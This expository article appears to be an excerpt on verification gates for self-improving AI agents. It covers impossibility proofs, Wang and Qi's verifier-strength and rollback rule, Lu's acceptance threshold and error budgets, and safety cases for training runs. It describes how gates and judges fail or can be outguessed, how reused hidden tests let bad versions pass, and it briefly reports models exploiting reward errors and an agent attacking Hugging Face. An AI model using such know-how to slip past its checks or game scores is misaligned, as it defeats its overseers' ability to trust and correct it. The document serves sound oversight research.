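Wang and colleagues also explain why rereading old logs has limited value. Suppose a failure has two equally likely causes that need different repairs, and the logs produced by each cause overlap by 0.8, on a scale where 0 means the logs identify the cause and 1 means they give no information about it. By their formula, the chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least 16% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8²), however the optimiser analyses the logs. Running a draft can reduce the error further because it supplies new evidence.

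### What no automatic gate can guarantee

*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a program that refers to its own code. Suppose a program is good if it outputs 1, and the current program outputs 0. The proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the replacement's own code. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better. If the gate rejects it, the replacement outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. A standard theorem guarantees that such self-referring programs exist.

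Adding randomness to the gate doesn't get around the proof. If a gate that tossed coins were wrong at most a third of the time on every input, a computer could try every sequence of tosses and return the more likely verdict. The result would be a gate without randomness that is always right, which the proof rules out. Keeping the gate secret makes the program that defeats it harder to build, but that program still exists, and a system that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict them. The proof doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

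A gate can still keep one of the two guarantees. A Gödel machine never accepts a change without a valid proof, but any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. Another option is to limit each program's running time and the number of candidates. The gate can then run every candidate up to the time limit and find one with a better score if there is one. The self-referring program fails this test because running a copy of the gate exceeds the time limit.

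But these limits restore the guarantee only for the measured score, which can rise while the true score falls. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and counts only answers that arrive within the time limit. The first version solves every task, but too slowly to get any credit. Each update makes the system fast enough on one task but unable to solve another that was still too slow to count, so the measured score rises while the number of tasks it can solve falls.

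| Accepted updates | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate's decisions are correct on the measured score every time, and no version cheats or refers to the gate. Occasional retesting with a longer time limit would expose the loss, although nobody knows how quickly such losses could grow if the system adapted to the retesting schedule. The example shows that a long series of accepted updates may not improve the system, but it is a constructed worst case, so it doesn't show how often real updates behave this way.

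### Measuring the verifier and the way back

Wang and Qi, of the software company Uniphore, propose a rule for platforms that repair their own agents. A change may go live without human approval only if the platform can restore the old version without using the verifier again, and if the verifier's measured strength reaches a minimum based on how much harm a bad change would do. If either condition is unmeasured, the platform refuses to adopt the change and records what is missing. A rejection, by contrast, means that the platform evaluated the change as worse.

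Their measure of strength, the verifier's correlation with a trusted reference, is the Matthews correlation:

σ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct outputs that the verifier accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of incorrect outputs that it accepts and rejects. A verifier that always gives the same verdict has a strength of 0, though its accuracy could be high if most outputs deserve that verdict.

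Wang and Qi tested a language-model judge on 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks, using mainly the final state of the database as the reference. The judge accepted 30 of the 38 successful attempts and 4 of the 42 failed ones, which gives a strength of 0.70. The errors came from only three tasks, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.36 to 1.00. Another verifier had a strength of 0.67 but accepted 21% of failed attempts, compared with the judge's 10%. They therefore recommend a separate limit on false positives where a wrong acceptance could do serious harm. Showing that the false-positive rate is at most 5% would require testing the verifier on about 59 different failed tasks with no wrong acceptances.

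Strength also depends on how common good outputs are. If only 5% of the attempts had succeeded, the same judge with the same error rates would have had a strength of about 0.45. A strength measured on a balanced set may therefore be too high for a gate where most proposals are bad. It is also based on verdicts on single attempts, while a gate has to compare two versions over many attempts.

A case from the company's own platform shows why a verification signal's strength needs to be measured. Before training a model, the platform used a language-model judge to score the variety of the training examples. The judge was supposed to lower the score if a few source tasks supplied most of the examples. With three source tasks, it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the largest task supplied a third of the examples or more than four-fifths. Removing all information about the imbalance didn't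 change the score.

The same failure occurred in 9 of 37 configurations, without any error message. All nine used the smallest of three judge models. That model also ran most of the configurations, but both larger judges detected the imbalance on identical inputs. The smallest judge did respond to the imbalance in other settings. With six source tasks, for example, its score fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as the imbalance grew. A developer who tested only that case would have concluded that the gate worked.

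One suggested test is to remove the property that the judge is supposed to assess and see whether its score changes. Stating the requirement as a number also helped. When the instructions capped the score at 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, the judge applied the cap in every such setting. Any change to the judge's model or instructions invalidates the earlier measurement of its strength.

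Wang and Qi simulated weaker verifiers by reversing some of the reference verdicts, then used the results to choose among eight versions of an agent. As verifier strength fell from 1 to about 0, the chosen version's success rate fell by 6.7 percentage points, but this trend wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23), and a second set of tasks showed no trend. The eight versions were too similar for the choice to matter much, and confirming the effect would take about 220 test tasks instead of 20. Wang and Qi derive no universal threshold and recommend that each platform calibrate its own.

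The evidence for keeping the old version is stronger. Restoring a saved prompt returned the agent to its original behaviour, apart from normal variation between runs. When the researchers hid the old prompt and had a model write a replacement, the share of tasks with the same outcome as before was 16 points lower than expected from normal variation. The gate also rejected all three replacements, so a platform without a saved copy could have been unable to undo the bad change.

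Restoring the previous version, even perfectly, doesn't undo what happened while the change was live. Three accepted changes altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Successes turned into failures about as often as the reverse, so the average success rate barely moved, and a developer who watched only that average would have missed most of the effect.

The proposed rule doesn't limit this effect. A prompt edit can meet both conditions and still cause an agent to issue refunds that nobody can recover. A platform would also need to limit which actions a new version can take and how many real cases it handles before further checks.

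Wang and Qi let prompt, tool and skill edits run unattended on their platform but require human approval for weight updates. They could restore the previous weights, but the verifier for those updates is a learned judge of the kind that failed silently. Only prompt edits went through the full set of experiments. Weight updates weren't tested, so they base the approval requirement on the definitions and the judge's failure rather than on a comparison of outcomes.

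### When is a higher score evidence of improvement?

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives a sufficient condition for accepting a new version because of its score. Both versions attempt the same m tasks, and the gate averages the difference between their scores on each task. It accepts the new version only if

average gain > τ + b + √(2 × ln(1/δ) / m)

Here τ is the real gain the developers require, b allows for differences between the test and actual use, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of adopting a version that doesn't achieve that gain. With 500 tasks, δ = 5% and both τ and b set to 0, the measured gain must exceed about 11 percentage points. This threshold is cautious because the formula allows for the widest possible variation between tasks.

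The tasks must be fresh, and the developers must finalize the new version and set the number of tasks before they see any results, so they can't keep adding tasks until the version passes. The value of b must also come from outside the test. In one of Lu's examples, a faulty measure shows the best possible gain on every task, although the new version is as bad as possible. If b is 0, adding tasks only strengthens the misleading evidence for adopting the version, but a large enough b makes the gate reject it.

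A higher score doesn't show what kind of change produced it. Lu compared two ways of repairing small logic programs in 36,864 paired runs. In the largest setting, using the verifier's counterexamples cut the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10, but both methods could solve exactly the same 2,187 problems. Letting the repair program edit more of the code made new problems solvable. Under a fixed limit on checks, either change could raise the score, but wider editing permissions also allow actions that earlier tests never covered, so they need their own review.

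### How gate errors accumulate

A gate that is usually right can still be very likely to make a mistake over a long run. If it has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each of 20 harmful proposals, and the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The table shows how this chance depends on the error rate.

| Harmful proposals | 5% error each | 1% error each | 0.25% error each |
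|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 22% |

An error budget limits the chance of any wrong acceptance over the whole run. The developers choose a total, such as 5%, and divide it among the proposals the gate will test. With 20 proposals, each can have at most a 0.25% chance of being wrongly accepted. The total chance of a wrong acceptance is then at most 5%, even if the errors are not independent, as long as each limit holds regardless of earlier results. Rejected proposals also use up their share of the budget, because each could have been wrongly accepted.

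Under Lu's formula, reducing the error from 5% to 0.25% at the same margin exactly doubles the number of tasks each proposal needs, from 500 to 1,000. Testing 20 proposals with fresh tasks each time would take 20,000 tasks, which creates an incentive to reuse one hidden set.

Reusing a hidden test can remove its protection entirely. Suppose the test is one task chosen at random from 20, and each of 20 bad candidates can solve only one task, different for each candidate. A candidate tested alone has a 5% chance of passing. But if the gate tests all 20 on the same hidden task, one is certain to pass. Each rejection raises the next candidate's chance, which reaches 100% after 19 rejections.

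If nobody knows how many proposals there will be, the developers can give the first one half of the budget, the second a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds the budget, but the tenth proposal gets only about 0.005% and needs about 1,660 tasks for the same 11-point margin. The gate would also reject many small but real improvements. Developers can partly avoid these problems by letting the system search freely in isolation, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, and submitting only the final version to the gate. One test on fresh tasks then replaces many, and the combined gain is easier to detect than the gain from each small step.

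An error budget limits the chance of wrongly accepting a change, but not the damage that change could do. A 5% chance of adopting a slightly worse prompt for an hour may be acceptable, while the same chance of releasing private data probably isn't. The budget should therefore be smaller for changes whose effects are harder to undo.

### Safety cases for training runs

No gate can determine a goal that its evidence doesn't reveal. Lu shows that if two possible goals require incompatible answers and the system can't tell which one applies, it can avoid being wrong under either only by giving no answer. If only a person knows the goal, that person has to supply it, but can do so once in advance instead of approving every change.

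People can't approve each update to a large model's weights during training, but they can decide whether the training run should continue. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose and setting. Developers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have long used similar arguments.

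For a training run, the argument would need, besides the final model's test scores, evidence about how often the reward accepts bad behaviour, whether the model has learned to exploit those errors, and what its agents can access during training. Restoring a saved checkpoint brings back the old weights but doesn't undo an agent's actions outside the test environment, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The developers would also have to revise the safety case as the model changed, because evidence from an early checkpoint may not apply to a later one.

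Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue training, so missing evidence becomes a reason to stop. Someone still has to judge whether the safety case is good enough. If the reviewers work for the developer or see only evidence that the developer selected, they may miss the same problems as the people who wrote the safety case.
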